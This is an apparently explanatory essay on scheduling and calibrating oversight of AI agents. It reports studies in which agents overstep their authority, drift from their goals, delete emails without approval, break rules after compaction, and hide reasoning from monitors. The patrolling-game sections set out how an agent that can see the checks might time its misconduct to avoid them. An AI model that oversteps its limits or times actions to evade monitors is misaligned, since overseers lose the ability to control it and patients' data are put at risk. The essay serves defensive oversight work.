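So far the detection probability of 0.8 has been an assumption. An overseer can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the check finds. They choose a kind of fault, write it into copies of real sessions or instruct a copy of the agent to commit it, and mix the results with ordinary sessions. Then they run the usual check without telling the reviewers which sessions contain planted faults.

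If the check finds 40 of 50 planted faults (again, assumed numbers), the estimate is 80%. Fifty cases is a small sample, however, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much that matters. With q for the share found, n for the number planted and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of about 67% to 89%. After Monday's clean check, the chance of a fault could therefore be from 0.6% to 1.7%. Finding 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to 74–85%, so four times the work roughly halves its width.

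Intervals matter most when an overseer is choosing between checks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways of finding sessions in which an agent claimed success but had failed. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, a small statistical model found 72% of the false successes (interval 63 to 80%), while the best language model acting as judge found 13% (interval 8 to 17%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The two methods also caught partly different cases, which is a reason to run both.

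A detection probability applies to a particular pairing of agent and monitor. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave agents a second task alongside one from its existing test suite, while another model looked for signs that the agents were pursuing something else. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February shows that detection varied with the relative strength of the two models. When a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the old estimate may no longer apply, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

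Planted cases may also differ from real ones. People plant the faults they can think of, which are likely to be the ones they designed the check to find. An agent told to misbehave may go about it differently from one that misbehaves unprompted, and may do it badly. In one planted task, OpenAI's monitor did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could see only the models' actions. OpenAI attributes this to Astra being worse at hiding the violation, not less intent on hiding it. A high catch rate can therefore be due more to poorly hidden violations than to a good monitor.

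An average detection rate can also hide a kind of fault that the check always misses. A check that finds all 40 examples of one fault and none of 10 examples of another scores 80%, and repeating it will never find the second fault. The overseer should report a separate rate for each kind of fault, even though this makes every interval wider. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found large differences of this kind in monitors built from language models, which missed many cases of flattery and bias but rarely raised false alarms about them. For kinds of misbehaviour that left easily quoted text, asking the monitor for evidence led to many more false alarms.

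METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without the company's knowledge or permission. It also considered whether the agents might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. The report concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it highly robust.

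METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes monitoring systems that caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Their detection probability can't be calculated from these catches, because nobody knows how many instances went unnoticed. METR also ran a test closer to a planted case, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned this in private notes. METR judged that monitors able to read those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the same attempt would have been very hard for a current model, whose planning the monitors could read.

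That is useful evidence about which signal mattered, but it came from one skilled person at one company and doesn't give a rate. The terms of the exercise also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and redact or anonymise that information. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Its conclusions may well be right, but they are based only on companies that chose to take part and didn't withdraw.

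### The burden of false alarms

A detection probability is of little use without a false-alarm rate, especially when faults are rare. Suppose a service has one million sessions a day, 10 of them bad, and a check has a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (all assumed numbers). The check catches 8 of the bad sessions and misses 2. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 good ones, so reviewers get 1,008 alerts. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 800 and raises the probability that a session is bad from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 126. But at five minutes an alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes 84 hours.

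In general, the share of alerts that are real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of sessions that are bad, d is the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. Benchmarks tend to hide the effect of p, because their designers include plenty of bad cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and nearly every alert was correct. The same paper then takes a detector that finds 63% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate and works out what would happen at more realistic failure rates. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of its alerts are real. If 1% fail, about one in seventeen is.

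The kind of harmless session the agent handles matters about as much. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied a detector that looks good by the usual measure. Given one attacked session and one harmless one, it ranks the attacked session as more suspicious 88% of the time. But with attacks in 2% of sessions and the alarm set to catch about 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of alerts were real when the harmless sessions were all ordinary, and only 4% when they were all difficult cases. The practice's agent might legitimately send large batches of records to insurers, and the overseer couldn't tell from a supplier's published false-alarm rate how often those sessions would trigger false alerts.

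In practice, overseers often set the alarm threshold by how many alerts people can read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends choosing the false-alarm rate this way, but warns that coarse scores limit how low the rate can go. A monitor that scores sessions from 0 to 10 can't distinguish between two sessions that both get a 10. If 0.5% of harmless sessions get a 10, the overseer can't lower the false-alarm rate below 0.5% without switching the monitor off. With a million sessions a day, even the strictest setting would produce 5,000 false alerts daily.

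Overseers also need to decide whether to count false alarms per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity each time the model calls a tool. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per call would produce at least one flag in about 69% of episodes. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. Either figure would be intolerable if each flag halted the agent, although 5% per call sounds modest.

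A common answer is to run a quick check on everything and a more thorough one on whatever it flags. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, the 1,008 alerts in the example become about 17, of which 7 are real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a similar two-stage search, in which the first stage sent 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to the second. The second stage can't recover anything the first one missed, and it helps much less if both checks flag the same harmless sessions.

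Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Someone who has dismissed 9,999 alerts in a row is unlikely to examine the next one carefully, so the detection probability of the whole system, including its human reviewers, may be well below that of its software. To measure the whole system's detection probability, an overseer has to plant test cases that reach the human reviewer.

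### How long the signals will last

All these estimates describe checks as they work now. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how those checks might stop working. The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, based on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, a literature review, and the team's own analysis. The table lists the main signals.

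| Signal | What it offers now | Why it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, the steps a model writes out before acting | The most informative signal | Models may do more of their reasoning internally |
| Actions | A minimum level of oversight, good for obviously incriminating acts | Tasks are becoming harder for people to understand |
| Behaviour in tests | Evidence about a model before deployment | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust |
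| Memory and messages between agents | Text that overseers can read | Future systems may store memories in a form people can't read, or keep learning during deployment |
| Internal activity | Simple detectors already in some commercial use | Advanced methods aren't ready to replace the other signals, and future models may be harder to interpret |

These are expert judgements about likelihood and severity, and they cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor's personal view is that present oversight is "Not great, not terrible", because people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad but have much more trouble finding a fault that the model itself isn't aware of.

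UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises several disagreements among the experts. They disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely inside the model will replace those that reason in text. If they do, overseers will lose one of their strongest sources of evidence. They also disagreed about whether watching actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. Someone who thinks it will be enough can deploy a model with less proof that it is aligned. Another disagreement was about honeypots, which are staged situations meant to bring out misaligned behaviour. A honeypot that the model recognises reveals little about how it behaves otherwise, which is the same problem that Kovařík and colleagues raise. Developers can also train a model to be honest or to reason more openly, but it is unclear whether the effects of that training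 would carry over to real use.

New evidence on the first of these has appeared since May. In the spring, METR had found that the most advanced models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and took this as a reason to think that monitoring the text would work. By September, the Astra system card had reported that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold, a figure it attributes to UK AISI.

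OpenAI had monitors answer questions about what the model had done, using its reasoning text alone, its actions alone, or the full record. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning and from the full record, but easier from its actions. Most of the loss came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitors needed, and much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. Astra was also far better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (fragments of words), it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor.

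OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor, so the model may be safer even though its overseers are less able to confirm it. The company is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning does not come from a change in the model's design. The experts' dispute about new designs may matter less than it appeared to in May, because the signal can weaken without a new design. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters he expects monitoring of models' thoughts to keep getting harder.

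An overseer can't stop this, but can notice it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes guidelines for overseers to document how many misses and false alarms they will tolerate, and to recalibrate on a schedule and after major changes to the system. At the medical practice, recalibrating would mean planting the same 50 faults again after the supplier replaces the model. If the check now finds 24 of them instead of 40, its detection probability is about 48%, and a clean result reduces a 5% chance of a fault to 2.7% instead of 1.04%. With a ceiling of 2%, a clean result would no longer be enough.

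## Setting how often to check

After Monday's clean test, there was a 1.04% chance that something was wrong with the medical agent. That chance starts to rise as soon as the agent goes back to work, and the overseer has to check again before it reaches the ceiling.

### How doubt grows between checks

Let h be the chance that a sound agent changes for the worse on a given day, and p₀ the chance that it was already faulty just after the last check. Assume that h is the same every day and that a faulty agent never recovers by itself. The agent is then sound after t days only if it was sound to begin with and came through every day since, so

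probability that something is wrong after t days = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − h)^t

With an assumed h of 0.002, or one chance in 500 a day, the probability rises from Monday's 1.04% to a 5% ceiling just after day 20. By day 30, when the practice manager asks what the agent is like now, it is 6.8%, even if nothing alarming has happened since Monday.

The overseer needs the fewest checks by waiting until the probability is almost at the ceiling. Write c for the ceiling and d for the detection probability, and ignore false alarms for the moment. A clean check at the ceiling raises the chance that the agent is sound from 1 − c to (1 − c)/(1 − cd). The number of days it takes to fall back to 1 − c is

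t = ln(1 − cd) / ln(1 − h), or roughly cd/h

| Detection probability | Chance of a fault after a clean check at 5% | Gap if h = 0.002 | Gap if h = 0.01 | Average life of a fault if h = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 25 days | 5 days | 13 days |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 20 days | 4 days | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 12 days | 2 days | 18 days |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 5 days | 1 day | 22 days |

At the lower h, even a perfect check keeps uncertainty below the ceiling for only 25 days, because it can't detect later changes. A daily check can do so continuously only if its detection probability is at least h/c, which is 4% here.

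All four schedules at h = 0.002 meet the same ceiling, but some find faults sooner than others. On average, a new fault goes undetected for half the gap between checks, plus a full gap for each check that misses it. The average time to detection is 15 days with the strongest imperfect check and about 22 days with the weakest. The ceiling limits the highest probability in each cycle, and with the weakest check the probability stays close to that limit all the time. An overseer concerned about the damage a fault does while it lasts should prefer the stronger check even if both schedules cost the same.

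False alarms are another drawback of frequent weak checks. If each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on a sound agent, a clean result is slightly less reassuring. The gap for the 0.8 check stays at 20 days, but the gap for the 0.2 check falls from five days to just under four. The overseer would also get about one false alarm a year from the 0.8 check and between four and five from the 0.2 check.

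### Faults that a check misses every time

In the table, misses are assumed to be random, so the next check could still find a fault that the last one missed. But if a check has a persistent blind spot, it will miss any fault there every time. For example, a monitor that reads only the agent's emails will never detect a fault that shows up only in the billing system.

Suppose that a fifth of bad changes fall into such a blind spot and, generously, that the overseer catches the rest immediately and takes those agents out of service. If 1,000 agents start out sound and h is still 0.002, about 791 haven't changed by day 117. Of the 209 that have, the overseer has caught 167, and the other 42 are still at work. So 42 of the 833 agents with a clean record are faulty, or just over 5%.

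The overseer can therefore keep to the 5% ceiling only until about day 117, however often the check runs. With a more realistic check that catches four-fifths of the visible faults each time, the problem becomes noticeable earlier because the checks have to get closer together. The first check is due after 25 days, and the next gaps are about 16, 14, 11 and 9 days. The gaps shrink towards zero as day 117 approaches, because hidden faults take up more and more of the 5%.

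Adding a second check of a different kind works much better than running the first one more often. If the second check finds half of the hidden faults each time, running it once a month keeps the probability of a hidden fault below about 2.6% indefinitely, provided the first check still deals promptly with everything else. That leaves nearly half of the ceiling for the visible faults. Varying the checks can therefore matter more than running them frequently, and an overseer with money for one more check a month should usually choose one that can find faults the existing checks miss.

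A check that finds 80% of planted faults might have an 80% chance of finding each fault, or it might always miss the same fifth. In the first case, one check every 20 days can keep uncertainty below the ceiling indefinitely. In the second, the check can't keep it there past day 117. Rerunning the check on the planted faults it missed should show which case applies, since it would find about four-fifths of them in the first case and none in the second.

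### Quantities that can drift without limit

Besides the probability that something is wrong, an overseer may want to track a quantity, such as how many entries in the agent's appointment record disagree with the practice's real diary. A probability can't exceed 100%, but this total has no natural limit if the agent works from its earlier entries, because old errors can produce new ones.

Engineers usually track such quantities with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing value from noisy measurements. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when some measurements never arrive, as in a wireless network that loses messages. They found that the expected squared error stays bounded if the arrival rate is above a critical value, but can grow without limit if it is at or below that value.

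For a single quantity the threshold is easy to derive. Between measurements, the quantity is multiplied by a growth factor a and picks up some random noise with variance q. If the expected squared error is P and no measurement arrives, it becomes a²P + q at the next step. Now let a measurement arrive with probability λ, and suppose that it removes the error completely. On average the next error is

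(1 − λ)a²P + q

This stays bounded only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, so λ has to exceed 1 − 1/a². Real measurements are noisy, but the error they leave is limited, so the threshold is the same. For a = 1.2, it is about 31%. Sinopoli et al. simulated a growth factor of magnitude 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The error grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 30% but not at 40%.

Estimation error is large when the share of measurements that arrive is just above the threshold. With a = 1.2 and perfect measurements, the long-run squared error is about 7 times q if 40% of measurements arrive, 16 times q at 35%, and 156 times q at 31%.

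The threshold is so sharp because measurements arrive at random. At an arrival rate of 25%, the chance of missing k measurements in a row is 0.75^k, while the squared error grows by 1.44^k over such a run. The product is 1.08^k, which increases with k, so rare long gaps dominate the average. If a measurement instead arrives exactly every fourth step, the overseer gets the same number of measurements, and if they are perfect, the squared error never exceeds 7.5 times q. The most useful result for an overseer is probably that a guaranteed longest gap matters more than a good average rate, although a fixed timetable is vulnerable if the agent can learn it and time its actions around it.

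The 31% shouldn't be read as the share of an AI agent's work to review, because the theorem assumes a linear system with a known growth factor, Gaussian noise, and independent arrivals, and nobody has established a growth factor for an agent's errors. Logging failures also tend to cluster, which makes long gaps between observations more likely than they would be if arrivals were independent. When several quantities affect each other, a becomes the largest growth factor, and 1 − 1/a² is only a lower limit on the critical rate. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) analyzes cases where the required rate is different.

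The threshold also depends on which measure of error the overseer wants to keep bounded. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the expected error and the expected squared error have different critical rates. By the same argument as before, the expected error stays bounded if the arrival rate is above 1 − 1/a, or 17% for a = 1.2. At an arrival rate of 20%, the expected error is therefore bounded, but the expected squared error isn't. If large errors do disproportionate harm, the overseer should use the stricter threshold for squared error.

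### One overseer, many agents

So far the overseer has had one agent to monitor. Research on persistent monitoring studies a single sensor that must keep returning to many targets. *A Bilevel Optimization Scheme for Persistent Monitoring* (Hall, Beaver and colleagues, 2023) assumes that uncertainty about a target grows at a constant rate A while the target is unobserved. While the target is closely observed, uncertainty falls at the rate B − A, where B is greater than A, until it reaches zero.

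These rates imply a limit on how many targets one sensor can handle. In the long run, each target adds A units of uncertainty an hour, and each hour of observation removes B. The sensor must therefore spend at least a share A/B of its time on that target, and the shares can't add up to more than the whole of its time:

sum of A/B over all targets ≤ 1

If each agent produces an hour's worth of records per hour and a reviewer can review twelve hours' worth in an hour, A is 1, B is 12, and the reviewer can keep up with at most twelve agents. If an agent produces records faster than the reviewer can read them, B is less than A and the reviewer can't keep up with even one agent.

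Twelve is possible only if the reviewer can switch between agents instantly. Suppose that each switch takes five minutes, and that the reviewer catches up completely with one agent before going on to the next. With total switching time S in each round, the shortest possible round lasts

S / (1 − sum of A/B)

| Agents | Shortest round | Highest uncertainty, in hours of unread records |
|---|---|---|
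| 6 | 1 hour | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3 hours | 2.8 |
| 11 | 11 hours | 10.1 |
| 12 | no round is long enough | grows without limit |

A reviewer who easily handles six agents may therefore be too quick to assume that eleven would take about twice the effort. If unread records are limited to three hours' worth, this reviewer can handle at most nine agents.

Hall and colleagues look for the shortest repeating route on which the sensor reduces every target's uncertainty to zero at each visit. They assume such a route exists, because proving when it does is still an open problem for their model, in which the sensor has to travel across a plane and senses less well from farther away. The problem is easier for an overseer who only has to move between screens.

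An overseer with spare capacity has to decide how to allocate it. In *Multi-Agent Persistent Monitoring of Targets with Uncertain States*, Pinto, Andersson and colleagues (2020) minimised the average squared error across all targets, but a good average can hide one badly neglected target. In *Optimal Minimax Mobile Sensor Scheduling Over a Network*, also from 2020, they minimised the worst uncertainty that any target reaches, which suits a ceiling on uncertainty much better.

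They proved that in the best division of time, every target's uncertainty reaches the same peak. If one target's peak were lower than the rest, the sensor could spend a little less time there and return to the others sooner, which would lower the highest peak. If the designer weights the targets by importance, the weighted peaks are equal instead. In *Minimax Multi-Agent Persistent Monitoring of a Network System*, Pinto, Welikala and colleagues (2022) extended the method to several sensors by dividing the targets into clusters with one sensor each and trading targets between clusters as long as this helps. They also showed that it may be best to ignore a target completely if its uncertainty levels off by itself below the peak of the other targets.

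The equal-peak rule also applies to the doubt formula. If the overseer uses checks with a detection probability of 0.8 and wants doubt about every agent to peak at 5%, an agent with h = 0.01 needs a check every 4 days, and an agent with h = 0.002 needs one every 20 days. One check a day in total is then enough for twenty agents with h = 0.002, or for ten of them and two with h = 0.01.

The model that Pinto and colleagues use has no hard limit like the twelve-agent one, because regular visits, however short, keep the error bounded. While the sensor is watching, uncertainty falls faster the larger it is, so one look after a long absence reduces it a lot. Which model fits depends on what the overseer needs to know. Looking up the medical agent's current permissions takes a minute, no matter how long ago the last check was. But finding out whether it mishandled any of several hundred exchanges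 means reading them, and the backlog grows each day the overseer doesn't check.

### How quickly agents change

All the schedules depend on h, which experiments on AI agents don't measure directly. Most of these experiments deliberately put agents under pressure and count violations per task or per run. They still provide evidence about whether the risk is steady, which the formula assumes.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which four models managed a simulated stock portfolio. Their instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, but they also received emails and news articles that argued for the opposite. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget an agent put into stocks that suited its goal than it did without this pressure.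 When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. More forceful instructions removed most of this drift.

The agents did worse when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the real one. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, although the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. To find out why, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. This suggests that the drift came more from the agents copying the pattern of their own earlier actions than from the length of the text. But most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

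In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation and found practically no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the settings. For such agents, a low h measured from a clean start is weak evidence of how they will behave after inheriting another agent's record.

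*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of an agent breaking its instructions rose with time. Coding agents carried out 12 tasks in a row under a rule to put one value ahead of another, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. In one setting, the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at the start and broke it in every run by the ninth task, whereas two other models rarely broke it. Even a seemingly harmless override for the sake of security departs from what the overseer believes the agent is doing, and a check of the first task would have missed it.

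Other experiments found that most of the change comes early. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. Across 25,207 runs, the most capable models overstepped in 43 to 61% of their runs, mostly by collecting too much data early in the task. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without overstepping, so the shortcuts were generally avoidable. These rates would be far too high as an estimate for ordinary work, because the stress test puts a temptation into every task.

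In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps answering like the cautious assistant it normally is during a session, for instance by denying that it has a favourite programming language. They used 57 real sessions, nearly all of them software work. At various points they copied the agent's state, questioned the copy and then discarded it, so that the test couldn't affect the session. The model's answers had already changed by the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and the change faded slightly afterwards. The size of the change is uncertain, because different AI judges disagreed even about its average direction. A change in manner is also very different from a change in aims. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all.

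The longest of these experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran for 15 days. It had five simulated towns of ten agents each, with the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. Cumulative violations in the Gemini 3 Flash town rose almost in a straight line, as they would at a steady rate. In the mixed town they rose quickly and then levelled off. Euronews (2026) reports more than 680 violations in the Gemini town, 183 in the Grok town in the four days before all its agents died, two in the GPT-5 mini town and none in the Claude town. Claude agents did commit crimes in the mixed town. The published figures come from one representative run per town, so the exact totals matter less than the differences in how violations accumulated over time.

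These results show that h differs between agents, and it may also change over time for any one agent. If the danger is greatest at the start, the overseer should begin with short gaps between checks and lengthen them. An agent whose h falls from 0.01 to 0.001 after its first weeks needs a check every four days at first and every 40 days later. The earlier finding that violations rise as routine material builds up in memory supports shortening the gaps as the agent ages instead. To find out which pattern applies, the overseer can use the copy-and-question method of Ding and colleagues, putting the same questions to copies of the agent at intervals.

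One practice would need four years without a bad change to rule out h = 0.002 with 95% confidence, because an agent with that value has a 5% chance of going about 1,500 days without one. A thousand practices could collect as many agent-days in a day and a half if their agents go wrong independently.

### Events that call for a check at once

Much of the danger may come from particular events, with little happening on the days between. If an event has a chance j of making a sound agent faulty, then

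probability after the event = 1 − (1 − probability before)(1 − j)

Just after a clean check, when the probability is 1.04%, an event with a j of up to 4% keeps it under the 5% ceiling. At 3%, the limit for j is about 2%. An event calls for an immediate check unless the overseer has good reason to think its j is below the current limit.

The best-studied event of this kind is compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an inbox under an instruction to get approval before deleting anything. It never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 afterwards. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. Restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved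 deletions to 13, so a reminder helps but does not replace a check.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) traces the cause to rules missing from the summary. Agents never crossed the boundary when the summary kept the rules, but crossed it in 87% of cases when the summary left them out. Evidence from real sessions is weaker. Counting only rules that came up again, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents broke 7 of the 24 rules that a summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). That difference could easily be chance. The j for compaction could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the way to certainty, depending on the task and the summary. But the overseer can read the summary to see whether the rules are still there, which is easier than estimating j.

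*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents that modify themselves as they work can become less safe through changes to their model, memory, tools or workflow. Retraining a model on its own output could weaken its safeguards even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory can have a similar effect when an agent stores interactions that earned good feedback, then uses them as a guide in situations that only look alike. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on which memories an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. Those controls could also alert the overseer to a large change.

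| Event | Reason for concern | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Old test results and detection rates may no longer apply | The standard tests, including planted faults |
| The agent gains a tool or permission | It can do harm that no earlier test covered | What it can now reach, and its first uses of the new access |
| Someone imports, edits or merges its memory | Old notes can guide new decisions | A copy of the agent with its current memory |
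| The software compacts its history | The summary may omit rules | The summary itself |
| Someone changes its instructions | Some models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing the old goal | Its next few decisions |
| It takes over another agent's work | It may continue that agent's drift | The record it inherited |
| It starts working with other agents | Claude agents behaved differently in the mixed town of Akkil and colleagues | The messages between them |

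Even if the overseer checks after each of these events, it still needs a regular schedule, because it can respond only to events it knows about, and a supplier can replace a model without telling anyone. The h used to set that schedule should therefore include the chance of an unannounced change.

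## Deciding where and when to check an agent that may choose its moment

The schedules so far assume that an agent goes wrong at random, regardless of when the overseer checks it. But an agent with bad intent could choose its moment. If the overseer of the medical agent reviews its outgoing mail every Monday morning, such an agent would do best to send patient records on Monday afternoon, almost a week before the next review. The overseer therefore has to decide which part of the agent's work to check, and when, knowing that the agent may plan around those checks.

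### The patrolling game

Alpern and colleagues devised their patrolling game with airports and art galleries in mind. There are n places, and a patroller visits one in each period. An attacker picks a place and a starting time, and needs m periods in a row there to succeed. The patroller wins by visiting that place during those periods. The value of the game is the probability of interception when both sides play as well as they can.

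For the medical agent, the places could be the mailbox, the billing system and eight other systems it uses, and a period could be an hour. An attack is anything the agent shouldn't do that takes m hours, such as copying out the patient list in small batches.

The attacker can always limit the chance of being caught to m/n by fixing a starting time and choosing one of the n places at random, because the patroller can visit at most m of those places in m periods, whatever the route.

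If the places lie on a cycle, the patroller can reach that limit by starting at a random place and touring them in order. Any m periods in a row then cover m different places, and each place is equally likely to be among them. The value is therefore m/n, or 1 if the attack lasts at least as long as the tour. An overseer who can open any log at any time can always arrange the logs in a cycle.

The random start is essential. If the tour always begins at place 1 in period 1, an attacker who knows this knows the patroller will be at place 5 in periods 5, 15 and 25, and can safely attack place 5 in periods 6 to 8. With a random start, the attacker may know the order of the places but not how far the patroller has got.

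### Three schedules for ten places

Suppose an overseer has ten places to check and makes one check per period, and an attack lasts three periods. We assume for now that a check never misses an attack in progress and that the agent can't see the checks.

A tour with a random start catches the attack with probability 0.30, and the gap between checks of the same place is always 10 periods.

The overseer could instead reshuffle the ten places each round. It would still catch an attack that falls within one round with probability 0.30. If the attack covers the last two periods of one round and the first of the next, the probability of catching it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The gap between checks of the same place can reach 19 periods, when that place comes first in one round and last in the next.

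The overseer could also pick a place at random each period, regardless of earlier picks. The chance that three such checks all miss the attack is 0.9³, which leaves a 0.271 chance of catching it. A place can go unchecked for any length of time, and the chance that a given place goes unchecked for 30 periods is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

All three schedules make the same average number of checks during an attack, 0.3 per place. The results differ because catching the same attack twice is no better than catching it once. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2020) proved that for a given average, the chance of detection is highest when the number of checks per attack varies least. The tour never checks a place twice within three periods, while shuffled rounds occasionally do and independent draws do more often.

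Imperfect checks lower all these figures. With a detection probability of 0.8, the tour catches 24% of attacks and independent draws catch 22%. The tour still looks like the best choice, since it has both the highest chance of interception and the shortest gap.

### When the agent can see the checks

An agent might notice a check because a reviewer asks it a question, or because a file it uses shows when someone last opened it. Suppose the agent learns of every check as it happens and knows what kind of schedule the overseer follows.

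Under the tour, the agent waits until the overseer has checked the billing system and then has nine periods without a billing check. Under shuffled rounds, it waits for a round in which the billing check comes in one of the first seven periods, which happens in 70% of rounds. At least three periods of that round then remain, and the overseer won't return to billing during them. The chance of interception falls to zero under both schedules. Independent draws still catch 27.1% of attacks, because past checks don't help the agent predict the next one.

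*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) studies a patroller whom the attacker can recognise, but only at the place he plans to attack. She has to return to a base between visits and remembers only her current location. When an attack takes two periods and there are many places to patrol, wearing a uniform cuts her chance of intercepting it by a factor of four. With ten places, the paper's formula gives a drop from 10% to 2.6%.

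The attacker does best to strike in the second period after the defender leaves the place he is targeting. In the first period she is back at base and could return at once, but by the second she may well be at another place, too far away to get back in time. Her best reply is to stay at base about half the time when she could set out, which makes her location harder to guess.

Lin found that patrols can be just as effective when the attacker can see them. If patrols are scarce, the defender divides time into stretches as long as the attack and decides at random, separately for each stretch, whether to send a patrol at a fixed point in it. Any attack then includes exactly one such point, whenever it starts, and the attacker learns nothing about the next patrol from earlier ones.

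The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Lin's defender plans ahead, while the uniformed patroller decides afresh at each step and must keep returning to base. Lin's model is the better guide for an overseer of software, who can schedule checks in advance and doesn't have to return to a base between them.

Lin's model concerns patrols that pass every point of a perimeter, but the idea also works for ten separate places. The overseer can put nine of them into three groups of three that take turns. In each period, the overseer checks the tenth place with probability 11.1% and otherwise checks a random member of the group whose turn it is. A three-period attack on any of the nine places includes exactly one turn of its group, so the overseer catches it with probability 0.889/3, or 0.296. For an equally long attack on the tenth place, the probability is 1 − 0.889³, or 0.297.

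| Schedule | Chance of interception, checks unseen | Chance of interception, checks seen | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour with a random start | 0.30 | 0 | 10 periods |
| Freshly shuffled rounds | at least 0.28 | 0 | 19 periods |
| Independent draws | 0.271 | 0.271 | no limit |
| Groups taking turns | at least 0.296 | at least 0.296 | no limit |

Both schedules that still work after the agent has seen them depend on it not knowing the next draw. The overseer should make each draw just before the check and keep it off any system the agent can read. If next week's random checks were listed in the practice's shared calendar, the agent could predict them as easily as a fixed tour.

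### Limiting the gap without becoming predictable

Shortening the guaranteed maximum gap between checks makes the checks more predictable. If the overseer makes one check per period and must check each of ten places within ten periods, it can't return early to a place it has just checked, so the agent has a safe interval there. To remove that interval, the overseer must sometimes recheck a place immediately, which lengthens the gap for some other place.

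To keep uncertainty within bounds, an overseer needs to limit the gap between checks and also make the checks unpredictable. The limit keeps doubt about chance faults from growing past the ceiling, and the unpredictability makes it harder for an agent to choose a moment when it won't be checked.

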